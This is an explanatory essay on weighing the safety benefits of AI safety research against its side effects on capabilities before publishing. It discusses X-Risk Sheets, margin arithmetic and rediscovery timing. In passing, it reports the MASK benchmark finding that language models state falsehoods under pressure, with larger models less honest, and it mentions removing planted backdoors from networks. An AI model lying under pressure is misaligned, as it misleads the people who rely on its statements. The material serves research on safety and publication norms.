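# How to judge whether an AI safety result advances capabilities too much to release

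## What a capability externality is, and what a researcher has to decide

AI safety research aims to make AI less likely to cause harm, but some of it also makes AI systems better at ordinary tasks. Once such work is published, readers can use it for either purpose, including readers who only want more capable systems. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to weigh the safety benefit against the capability gain before publishing a result.

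Suppose a researcher wants language models, the systems behind chatbots, to repeat fewer falsehoods. She finds a small adjustment to a model's internal activity that achieves this. The adjusted model also scores higher on a general exam covering dozens of academic subjects. If she publishes, developers can use her method to build chatbots that mislead people less, but they can also use it just to build more capable models, so she has to decide whom to tell.

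*LinEAS* (2025) comes close to this case. It describes a way of steering a model's internal activity, which the team tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. With 1,024 training examples, steering raised accuracy by up to almost 5% under one scoring rule and 7% under another. The team also ran MMLU, a general exam, to check that this improvement had not made the models worse at other things. This was a reasonable concern, because a rival steering method given only 32 examples failed completely on MMLU for one of the models. The team used the MMLU score to look for a loss in general ability, and a researcher looking for an unwanted gain would need the same score.

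### The terms

People define safety research differently. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) includes all efforts to prevent or mitigate harms from AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide the field into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards such as misuse or hidden functions), alignment (making the model itself less hazardous, for instance less dishonest) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the wider system around the model). Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, propose a narrower definition that covers only research goals measurably separate from general gains in capability. On their definition, a method that helps only by making the model more capable is not safety research, whatever its inventor intended. The choice of definition matters little to the decision about release,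 because a result's side effect on capabilities is the same size under all three.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean such things as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its ability to make a series of decisions in typical environments. They specify "typical" because the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning implies that no method does best on every task that can be defined mathematically. "General" can therefore only refer to the kinds of task that people actually set.

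A capability externality is an increase in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work aimed at safety. The term is borrowed from economics, where an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe two ways in which safety research can advance capabilities. Safety and capability may be correlated, so that improving one also improves the other. Or people may repurpose a safety advance to make a system more suitable for deployment. The second route is easy to miss because it doesn't necessarily change benchmark scores. For example, a company that has held back an erratic model can sell it once someone has made it reliable, even if the model scores the same as before.

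### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the problem with a graph that plots three models on a safety metric and general capabilities. In a version with invented numbers, model A, the starting point, scores 60 on both. One researcher turns A into model B, which scores 75 on safety and still 60 on capabilities. Another turns A into model C, which scores 75 on both. Anyone who looks only at the safety metric will think the two researchers did equally well.

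Hendrycks and Mazeika regard B as the clearer improvement because the graph doesn't show how C affects overall risk. They do not claim that C is worse than A, and they say outright that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves. A more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily, but it can also act destructively more easily and is more useful to a malicious user. They draw on the old distinction between moral and intellectual virtues: an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. So C's 15 extra points of safety come with 15 extra points of capabilities, which could raise or lower the risk in ways the safety metric doesn't measure.

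Safety and capabilities research can each advance the other. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness, though people have reasons to do it other than safety. A system that plans further ahead can reach more difficult goals, but it may also act more prudently and avoid irreversible steps. Conversely, work on teaching a model what people want tends to make it more capable because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika put it, "users prefer smarter models".

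The standard example of such work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Developers find this useful because "helpful" is hard to define formally, but human ratings can convey it approximately, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains. The safety rationale is that consistently rewarding harmless behaviour will produce more of it. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adds that a freshly pretrained model is often erratic and bad at following instructions, and that RLHF for helpfulness also makes it more usable.

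Results of type B exist. Hendrycks and Mazeika point to anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ordinary image-recognition models get better at this as they get more accurate, but some methods improve it without substantially improving accuracy.

The graph compares models, but a paper usually releases a method, which other people can apply to models the researcher has never seen and combine with techniques she does not know about. Before publishing, she has to consider that a type C result will have different effects when every large developer has it than when only one university laboratory does.

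### What "truthful" contains

Hendrycks and Mazeika take truthfulness as a case in which a safety goal has a capability goal inside it. They split it into three parts:

- Accuracy is getting the facts right.
- Calibration is having the right degree of confidence. If a well-calibrated weather model gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them.
- Honesty is asserting only what one believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system in nearly these words, and a truthful one as a system that mostly avoids stating falsehoods.

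A more accurate model is more capable, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty rather than accuracy.

The parts are hard to tell apart from a model's outputs alone. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into those where the model lacks the ability to answer correctly and those where it is dishonest, and notes that the usual tests check only whether the output is correct. Distinguishing these failures requires knowing what the model believes, in some workable sense of the word.

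One way is to look inside the system using mechanistic interpretability, which is research that tries to work out the internal computations of a neural network. These computations depend on numerical weights that are set by training, not written by engineers. Researchers look for the parts of the network that do a particular job, then alter them to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), such techniques can sometimes determine what a system assesses to be true. In other cases researchers lack this insight, and so have no operational definition of honesty.

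The other way is to ask the model without pressuring it to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They also gave the model a prompt that created pressure to say something false, such as a request for a press statement in which the truth would be awkward. They measured honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with training computation, which would be 100% if the two orderings matched perfectly, was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

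The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the negative figure does not show that scale causes lying. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning. Their automated scoring agreed with human labels only 86.4% of the time. Still, the gap between the two correlations is wide enough to show that accuracy and honesty do not always increase together in practice, and that someone who improves "truthfulness" might be improving either.

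The researcher with the steering method needs to run another test before she decides anything, because the method may have made her model more accurate or more honest about answers it already had. If the unadjusted model gives the right answers to neutral questions but drops them under pressure, much of her gain is honesty. If it never had the right answers, the gain is accuracy, and her paper is closer to a capabilities paper than she thought.

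### Three decisions

If the researcher has done this and some of the gain is capability, the question "Is it safe to publish?" still combines three decisions, and her answer can differ for each.

A researcher first has to decide whether to do the work at all. Bucknall and colleagues note that the prospect of advancing capabilities with both good and harmful uses can, on its own, be an argument against pursuing a project, depending on the project and how much risk the people involved will accept. But she makes this decision when she knows least. In their study of safety benchmarks, Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which would be independent of general capabilities, and they put little trust in intuitive arguments about it. That seems a good reason to run a small private pilot rather than abandon a line of work on a hunch.

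Once a result is finished, the researcher faces a different comparison, between spreading the knowledge and holding it back. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a framework for judging whether disclosure does more to promote misuse or to help people guard against it. The framework covers only direct, intentional harm, and the paper presents it as one input among several, since publication also serves scientific progress and lets the public monitor research. It fits a capability externality imperfectly, because the truthfulness method could add to the risk without being misused, if it led a well-meaning developer to build a more powerful model before anyone could control it. The decision also depends on the counterfactual effect, which is the difference a release makes compared with what would have happened anyway. If another group is about to publish the same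 method, withholding it achieves little.

A researcher also has to decide who will see the result and in how much detail. She can publish part of it and withhold the rest. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate what AI search tools cite, reports its measurements but says that the templates for generating content, and other tools that would make misuse easier, will not be released. The team reasoned that manipulators can already buy the know-how, whereas defenders need the numbers to set priorities. Their concern was misuse, but the researcher with the steering method could do something similar by reporting how much truthfulness improved and keeping the procedure to herself. This would protect her less well, because a competitor may learn where to look just from hearing that something improves capabilities.

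It also matters who receives the work. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a state ahead in AI may refuse to share safety work with a rival for fear of helping it catch up, even if the leading state would happily use the work itself. A researcher can, without contradiction, pursue a project, decline to publish it, and show the full method to three colleagues.

### Infohazards and exfohazards

Researchers who hold results back for such reasons often call them infohazards, short for information hazards, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What are information hazards?* quotes his definition, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Here, "infohazard" means only information whose spread would speed up dangerous AI development.

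Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, argued for keeping "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as a spoiler for a book they are halfway through. A cheap recipe for nuclear weapons from household materials is different, because it might well benefit the person who knows it, while everyone else would prefer that nobody knew it. He chose "exfohazard" for that kind of information. One reader replied that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" to cover both kinds and should keep doing so. Both words remain in use for AI results. Yudkowsky's distinction highlights a problem for secrecy in this field, which is that the people best placed to exploit a capability result have every reason to want to hear it.

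### The methods on offer

The proposed methods deal with different parts of the problem. Reasoning about differential progress, meaning progress in safety relative to capabilities, involves judging whether a result leaves safety further ahead than it would otherwise have been. For a single paper, researchers can fill in an X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire designed by Hendrycks and Mazeika, and can test a model before and after applying their method to measure its effects on safety and capabilities. Before relying on such a test, they can correlate safety benchmarks with general capabilities to check whether the benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. Staged circulation, in which a few trusted people see a result first, is a way to learn how dangerous it is while it can still be contained. Inside organisations, secrecy rules determine who may hear about a project, and trusted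 reviewers from outside the project judge in confidence whether a result is safe to release. Earlier safety results, including RLHF, give some idea of how accurate such judgements turn out to be.

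## Comparing how far a result advances safety and capabilities

Reasoning about differential progress is older than the other methods. Bostrom devised it with weapons, pandemics and nanotechnology in mind, and AI researchers later applied it to their own papers.

### The principle

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for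 as long as possible. In his view, advances that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them and so increases its lead over potential enemies.

The principle applies even if no technology can be kept from being invented. *Differential technological development*, a forum post, quotes the "technological completion conjecture" from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), which says that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Timing would still matter, since a vaccine does more good if it arrives a year before an epidemic than a year after. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, and points out that the locks on his own house are worth having even though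 they won't stop a determined burglar. Withholding a paper offers the same kind of partial protection.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for governments, research funders and companies. They modeled it on climate policy, which has pushed low-emission technologies ahead of the ones they replace. In the 2022 version, they state it as a principle of "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". In their 2023 revision, they call it a "consideration" instead, and describe it as one way to find policies that then need a broader assessment. To use it, people must be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible.

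Besides technologies that increase risk, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish safety technologies, which modify a risky technology to make it less harmful; defensive technologies, which reduce the danger without modifying it; and substitutes, which offer similar benefits at less risk. The method for steering a language model towards the truth is a safety technology. It changes the model, so anyone who adopts it for safety also gets the capability gain. A defensive tool, such as a filter that catches AI-written fraud, doesn't change the model, so its inventor has less reason to worry about advancing capabilities.

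People often disagree about which technologies reduce risk. Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human intellect) among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He also cites missile shields, which look defensive but might make their owners more willing to strike first. He doubts that the category of risk-reducing technologies is defined well enough to be useful for new technologies, and recommends that independent evaluators regularly reassess what belongs in it.

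### The margin in months

Putting the safety effect and the capability effect in the same unit makes them easier to compare. The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Suppose that dangerous AI is 60 months away and that the safety work needed to control it will take 66. The margin, which is the time until dangerous AI minus the time needed for the safety work, is 60 − 66 = −6 months, so safety will be six months late. If publishing a result saves *s* months of safety work and brings dangerous AI *c* months closer, then

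new margin = (60 − *c*) − (66 − *s*) = −6 + *s* − *c*.

If a result saves 2 months of safety work and brings the danger 0.5 months closer, the margin improves from −6 months to −4.5. If it instead brings the danger 3 months closer, the margin worsens to −7.

Both *s* and *c* should measure the counterfactual effect of publishing. Suppose another group would find the capability insight in the second result within a month anyway. Publishing now brings that insight, and everything people later build on it, forward by a month at most. So *c* falls from 3 months to 1, and the margin becomes −5, which is better than not publishing. If another group would also find the safety insight within a month, *s* falls from 2 months to 1, and publishing leaves the margin at −6.

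| What the researcher publishes | Safety work saved (months) | Danger brought closer (months) | Margin (months) | Chance that safety is ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −6 | 31% |
| A result with a small capability gain | 2 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 35% |
| A result with a large capability gain | 2 | 3 | −7 | 28% |
| The same, if others would find the capability insight within a month | 2 | 1 | −5 | 34% |
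| The same, if others would find both insights within a month | 1 | 1 | −6 | 31% |

The margin is negative in every row, so if the dates were certain, safety would be late whatever she did. The results matter because the dates are uncertain. The last column assumes that the true margin follows a bell curve centered on the estimate, with a standard deviation of 12 months.

A single paper that changed the odds by four percentage points would be extraordinary, and the months in the table are large only to keep the arithmetic simple. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models, from 2017 to 2020, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

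### Safety work that can't be hurried

The calculation assumes that a month saved on any kind of safety work is worth the same. The forum post *A note about differential technological development* disputes this. It reports that researchers occasionally said their work was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities, and takes the view that most such work did more harm than good.

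The post supports this with a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A result that brings AGI two years closer leaves 24 years, too few for any of the four long pieces, even if the result also gets the other 900 person-years of work done.

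Suppose the 66 months in the illustration are a chain of theoretical work in which each step needs the one before, while a set of experiments done in parallel takes 40 months. A result that shortens the experiments by 2 months and brings the danger 0.5 months closer has a ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of safety. But the theoretical work still takes 66 months, so the margin goes from −6 to −6.5 months.

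One reader of the post found the argument convincing only if success requires a comprehensive theory of alignment. If a less rigorous craft is good enough to align the next generation of systems, researchers could use those systems to help align later ones. Another reader noted that the post's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. A third wanted numbers, because a project's effect on timing may matter less than its effect on the attitudes of the people who will build AI. These objections don't refute the arithmetic, but they reduce the number of results it applies to. A researcher who claims to have saved safety researchers two months should still be able to name the work they couldn't do until they had her result.

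### Ratio or difference

Hendrycks and Mazeika want research to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and they speak loosely of a safety-capabilities ratio. "Balance" can mean either a ratio or a difference, and the two can lead to opposite judgments of the same result. The result that saves 2 months of safety work and brings the danger 3 months closer has a ratio of 2 to 3. If machine learning research as a whole saves 1 month of safety work for every 10 months it brings the danger closer, this result's ratio is more than six times the average, and publishing it improves the field's ratio. But publishing it also worsens the margin by a month, from −6 to −7.

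The ratio is useful for choosing a project. A student who is going to write some machine learning paper that advances capabilities by 3 months should prefer this one, because an average paper with the same effect on capabilities would save only 0.3 months of safety work and leave the margin at −8.7. Once the paper is finished, however, she can also choose not to publish it, which keeps the margin at −6. The decision to publish therefore depends on the difference between the months of safety work saved and the months by which capabilities advance.

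A ratio also doesn't show the size of the effect. A result that saves 0.02 months of safety work and brings capabilities forward by 0.001 months has a ratio of 20 to 1, but improves the margin by only about 14 hours. A result that saves 10 months of safety work and brings capabilities forward by 9 has a ratio of about 1.1 to 1 and improves the margin by a month, though that difference may be unreliable if either estimate is uncertain.

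Results that bring safety and capabilities forward by the same amount of time leave the margin unchanged, which fits Bostrom's description of such advances as neutral. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, are more favourable to speeding up everything at once. They consider the risk of catastrophe in each period, so a civilisation that develops faster spends less time exposed at each level of technology. A richer society is also willing to give up more for safety, and faster growth makes society richer sooner. They make an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk. In the illustration, speeding up all research by 10% would cut the time to the capabilities from 60 months to about 54.5 and the time to safety from 66 months to 60, so safety would be about 5.5 months late instead of 6. The conclusion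 is different if laws, institutions and public understanding develop at their own pace while research speeds up.

### A formula for a single publication

Christiano allowed for this in a rough model of the whole safety field, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023), another forum post, quotes and adapts. The model has three quantities:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% or 10%, depending on the definition.
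- *B* is how much safety researchers accelerate capabilities if they ignore the side effects of their projects, compared with working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- *C* is how bad it is to accelerate capabilities by a month, compared with how good it is to accelerate safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

If *A* is 10%, the product of the three numbers is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1. For each month of progress the safety field makes, it does as much harm as losing a tenth of that month would, or a hundredth if *A* is 1%. These guesses suggest that an average safety paper is well worth publishing.

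They are less favourable to a paper with a large side effect. The margin calculation in effect uses a *C* of 1, because it counts only safety research. Christiano set it higher because a delay also allows time for other things that reduce the risk, and he expected the number to rise as the wider world responded to AI. With *C* at 10, even the result that saved 2 months of safety research and advanced capabilities by only half a month does harm worth 5 months of safety research. Whether to publish it therefore depends mostly on *C*, which nobody has measured.

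The post turns the model into three fractions for one publication:

1. the number of researchers who will apply the contents to alignment, over the number who will apply them to capabilities;
2. the capabilities progress that follows if people use the publication for alignment, over the progress that follows if they use it for capabilities;
3. the good done by accelerating alignment, over the harm done by accelerating capabilities.

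The post gives no rule for combining the fractions. Multiplying them would be a mistake, because a publication looks better as the first and third rise, but a high second fraction means that even people who use it for alignment will advance capabilities substantially.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* acknowledges that "hard numbers are essentially impossible to conjure" and puts little trust in researchers' intuitions about their own important ideas. It suggests that if the case for publishing depends on one of these almost unknowable factors turning out well, the result may not be safe to share openly. In a later note, the author withdrew some support for the post and agreed with a criticism by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Nanda had written that newcomers tend to overthink the harm of publishing, and that he would struggle to apply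 such a model to his own work. The author had come to think that someone so new to the field couldn't judge how dangerous a result was. The first fraction still seems worth thinking about, since a researcher can often name the groups likely to use her method.

### "Someone else will do it"

Some researchers argue, without using a formula, that someone else will soon do the work anyway. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal from the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, describes this as the best argument for not worrying about side effects on capabilities, and says someone else would probably do the work within six months. Its author mostly agreed, partly because they had avoided ambitious projects out of concern about capabilities, and each time someone else did the same thing soon afterwards.

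The author also worried that the consensus came from motivated reasoning and groupthink, since the people who held it wanted to continue their research and nobody had examined the question systematically. The author proposed that one to four people do this, possibly for as long as two years, and write guidelines on when to be concerned.

The author's experience is weak evidence for six months as a general figure, because someone who works in the mainstream of a field tends to have ideas that others there are about to have. The author thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, had a reasonable case for keeping some of its research secret because it worked outside the mainstream.

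In at least one case the delay was much longer. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out its intermediate steps, which makes the model better at multi-step problems. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an article by the AI safety company Conjecture, the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it was public, AI companies began training models to use it.

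RLHF is a more disputed case. A reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The reader excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The reader put the gap at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022.

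Someone in the same discussion disputed what this showed, arguing that ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. They added that the public would probably have noticed how good language models had become when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If they are right, the gap of two and a half years is the wrong measure. A researcher estimating the discount needs to consider when someone would have achieved the same effect by any method, which may be much sooner than anyone would have reinvented her method.

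Even if others would rediscover an insight in six months, how much that reduces the harm of publishing it now depends on how the insight speeds up capabilities work. If capability researchers are stuck without it, and publishing it would bring the danger 3 months closer, rediscovery six months later doesn't reduce those 3 months at all. But suppose the insight makes their work 5% faster for as long as they use it, which over 60 months would bring the danger about 2.9 months closer. If others would find it after six months, publishing now adds only six months of faster work and brings the danger only about 0.3 months closer. Likely rediscovery is therefore a much stronger argument for publishing a general efficiency improvement than for publishing a missing piece that everyone is waiting for.

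Conjecture makes two further objections. The first is that AI progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small step now can have large effects later. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replied that exponential growth is not evidence that such a step shortens the overall timeline by a larger amount. The arithmetic supports this reply. If capabilities double every 12 months, a one-time gain of 10% brings every later level forward by 12 × log₂(1.1), or about 1.65 months, whether the gain comes now or in four years. The absolute difference in capabilities grows, but the time gained stays at 1.65 months. For Conjecture's conclusion to hold, the gain would have to raise the growth rate, for example by attracting investment.

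The second objection is that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. A hundred papers that each bring the danger 0.05 months closer would together bring it five months closer. This is a good reason not to treat a small acceleration as zero, though the safety benefits of a hundred papers add up in the same way.

### Results that change what developers release

Besides speeding up research, a safety result can change what developers decide to release. *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), a forum post, describes how people may use a system more dangerously when it becomes safer. It cites a 1975 study by Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. In principle, this change in behaviour can cancel some or all of a safety gain, or even make the overall risk higher than before.

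A developer might, for example, release a model only if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 5%. It estimates the risk from its latest model at 8%, so it doesn't release it. A new safety method then reduces the risk to 4%, and the developer releases the model, which exposes everyone to a new risk. If the developer had been willing to release the model at 8%, the same method would have halved the risk.

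The usual reply to the worry is that developers show too little restraint for the effect to be strong. *Notes on risk compensation* makes this guess about AI in 2024, when safety concerns did little to keep developers from making their systems as capable as they could. The post adds that the effect could become strong if a successful system promised enormous benefits but carried large risks, because developers would then hold back much more. The guess therefore shouldn't reassure a researcher whose method would remove the reason for keeping a particular model off the market.

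Competition can produce the same result. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which models the trade-off between safety and performance, companies may respond to a safety breakthrough by moving to riskier systems to outcompete their rivals, until none of the benefit is left. But if more performance is already prohibitively expensive for them, they can't respond this way, and a safety improvement always reduces the risk.

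A separate problem is that some companies may adopt safety work more than others. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that cautious companies will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones. Cautious companies already test their models for longer before release, and their caution has exposed them to financial risks. The essay considers reckless companies more dangerous, so a new test could do harm if it slows down only the cautious ones. This argument applies to tests and standards that take time. It is weaker for a method that also makes models more useful, because even a reckless company would want to adopt it.

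Christiano rejects the idea of delaying AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. He also expects much of any delay to be temporary, because people would underestimate AI for longer, then catch up faster and more abruptly once they realised their mistake. He thinks most effective safety work will be done on systems close to posing a real risk, so an abrupt catch-up would leave less time for that work when time is most valuable.

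The commercial effect is part of *c* in the margin calculation, and one participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* tried to estimate it for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200–500 billion, that 2–5% increase might bring AGI one or two weeks closer. This is a guess about one of the most commercially important products in the field, and a typical paper has a far smaller effect on investment. But two weeks is about the 0.5 months in the illustration, so the effect through deployment can be as large as the direct effect considered there.

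### Rediscovery in 2026

The six-month estimate comes from 2019, and AI progress in 2026 is much faster. AI systems now do part of the research, so other groups will probably find a given capability insight sooner. If they would take two months instead of six to find the insight that makes research 5% faster, publishing it would advance capabilities by about 0.1 months instead of 0.3.

Faster rediscovery is a reason to publish more freely only if it affects capability insights more than safety insights. The time until dangerous AI may have shrunk as well. If everything happens three times as fast, the 60 months become 20, and the time lost by publishing is the same share of the time left as before. The safety benefit also shrinks if others would find the safety insight sooner. Capability insights are plausibly affected more in the case of the researcher's steering method if many groups are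 looking for ways to raise exam scores and few are working on honesty.

AI labour may also speed up safety work less than capabilities work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes a scenario in which AI labour massively accelerates capabilities development, and argues that people may then have to do a lot of safety work quickly. Suppose the 60 months shrink to 30, but the 66 months of safety work shrink only to 50 because part of it depends on slow human thinking. The margin then falls from −6 to −20 months. In that case, a result that shortens the slow part is especially valuable, because AI systems are unlikely to produce such a result soon. Making AI systems better at safety research might help with the rest, but *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that the bottlenecks in alignment are also bottlenecks in capabilities.

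A company that finds a valuable capability insight may keep it to itself, so somebody might find the researcher's insight within a month while most developers go without it for a year. If the danger comes from wide use, the year is the better basis for the discount.

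## Checking a single paper with a questionnaire and a before-and-after test

To use the margin calculation, a researcher needs to know roughly how far her paper advances both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed two ways to find out, the X-Risk Sheet and the before-and-after test. Both make her look for side effects she might otherwise overlook, though neither gives an answer measured in months.

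### The six questions on capabilities

An X-Risk Sheet has fifteen questions. The first eight are about how the work could reduce existential risk, which is the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential, and the last leaves room for clarifications. Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors answer questions 9 and 10 in writing, and tick a box for each of the other four if the answer is yes:

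- **Question 9, overview.** How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities? The simplest answer is an argument that it improves safety, together with an argument that it has no appreciable capability externality. Authors can also say what would change their minds.
- **Question 10, red teaming.** What is one way in which the work hastens general capabilities or existential risks? Here the authors play devil's advocate against their own paper.
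- **Question 11, general tasks.** Does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- **Question 12, general goals.** Does it help research towards any of a long list of goals? The list includes prediction, efficiency, scalability, carrying out clear instructions, helpfulness, reasoning and planning.
- **Question 13, correlation with general aptitude.** In people, does general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predict the skill in question?
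- **Question 14, safety via capabilities.** Does the work advance safety along with other capabilities, or as a consequence of advancing them?

Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a tick at question 11 as some evidence, though not decisive, that a paper doesn't improve the balance. They give no rule for combining the answers, so two authors who tick the same boxes could reach opposite decisions about publishing.

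Question 13 helps the researcher who made her model more truthful. Educated people tend to know more facts, so she would tick the box for the accuracy part of truthfulness. Education presumably does much less to make people honest, so she probably wouldn't tick it for the honesty part. The inference from people to machines is rough, but Ren and colleagues later measured the correlation across AI models directly.

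Some researchers reject the view behind Question 14. They argue that certain long-term safety problems can only be studied in models with better reasoning or truth-finding, so safety researchers need to advance those abilities themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on and can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing a project, but it is less useful to someone who has finished one and found that part of her safety gain came through a capability gain.

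The list in question 12 is so broad that almost any useful method helps with something on it. Whether authors tick the box therefore depends on how large an effect they are willing to ignore.

### Small effects in the example sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers. One is about adversarial training, in which an image classifier learns from pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. This makes the classifier harder to fool, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures and makes training considerably more expensive. Under question 10, Hendrycks and Mazeika note that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models, so the method may have an externality even though it makes the image classifier less capable.

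They leave boxes 11 and 12 empty anyway, for two reasons. They think the improvement to language models is a one-off with little potential for more, and they point out that it isn't part of the paper they are assessing. The first reason is a forecast, which later research can confirm or refute. The second is hard to accept from anyone deciding whether to publish, because building on an idea has the same effect whoever does it.

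The loss of accuracy is also a disadvantage. In question 8, authors consider whether their approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic utility, because developers under competitive pressure tend to avoid methods that do. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that most deployed image classifiers don't use adversarial training. A method that makes models perform worse is safer to publish, but it does little for safety until someone reduces the performance loss or a regulator requires the method.

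Another sheet is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for measuring whether an AI agent behaves morally. To run its experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a widely used software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that this contributes to general capabilities research, and efficiency is one of the goals in question 12. They still leave the box empty, because the modification was a minor part of the work and other tools already gave similar speedups. This argument about the counterfactual effect is good if the other tools were as easy to use.

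The sheet for Outlier Exposure is more speculative. This method trains an anomaly detector on many real examples of unusual inputs, which makes it better at spotting kinds it has never seen. Anomaly detection could in principle make training more efficient by improving active learning, in which a model picks the examples it is least certain about for people to label. Hendrycks and Mazeika discount this because active learning based on uncertainty wasn't very powerful at the time and the two fields had had little contact.

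They could say so with some confidence because the Outlier Exposure paper had been out for three years. An author deciding whether to release a new method has no such record, so she can only guess whether a neighbouring field will adopt it. The example sheets make that guess look easier than it is.

The remaining two sheets are also lenient. One covers Neural Cleanse, a method for finding and removing hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a neural network. In it, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that reliable detection could lead armies to trust AI more and so use it in weapons, but add that armies have strong incentives to do this anyway. The other covers a theoretical paper on why AI agents tend to seek power, and their whole answer to question 10 is "N/A". That defeats the purpose of the question, which is to make them play devil's advocate, and it probably means they didn't look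 very hard for an objection.

### Judging one's own work

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote Jiminy Cricket and Outlier Exposure with others, so they were assessing their own work there. But they were about as forgiving towards the other three papers, which suggests that self-interest isn't the only problem. Each excuse is plausible on its own, and the sheet has no threshold for how large an effect must be to count. An author who wants to publish can find a respectable reason to leave every box empty without writing anything false.

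There is still a case for asking authors first, because they know about the by-products of their work. Few outsiders would have noticed that the experiments on moral behaviour had produced a faster way to run GPT-2. Once authors report such by-products, reviewers from outside the project can judge whether they matter.

An author can also make her judgement stricter by setting a threshold before running the experiments. She might write under question 9 that a gain of more than one point on a general exam would change her mind about publishing. If she later measures a gain of three points, she can still explain it away, but a reader can see that she moved the threshold.

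### Sheets in later papers

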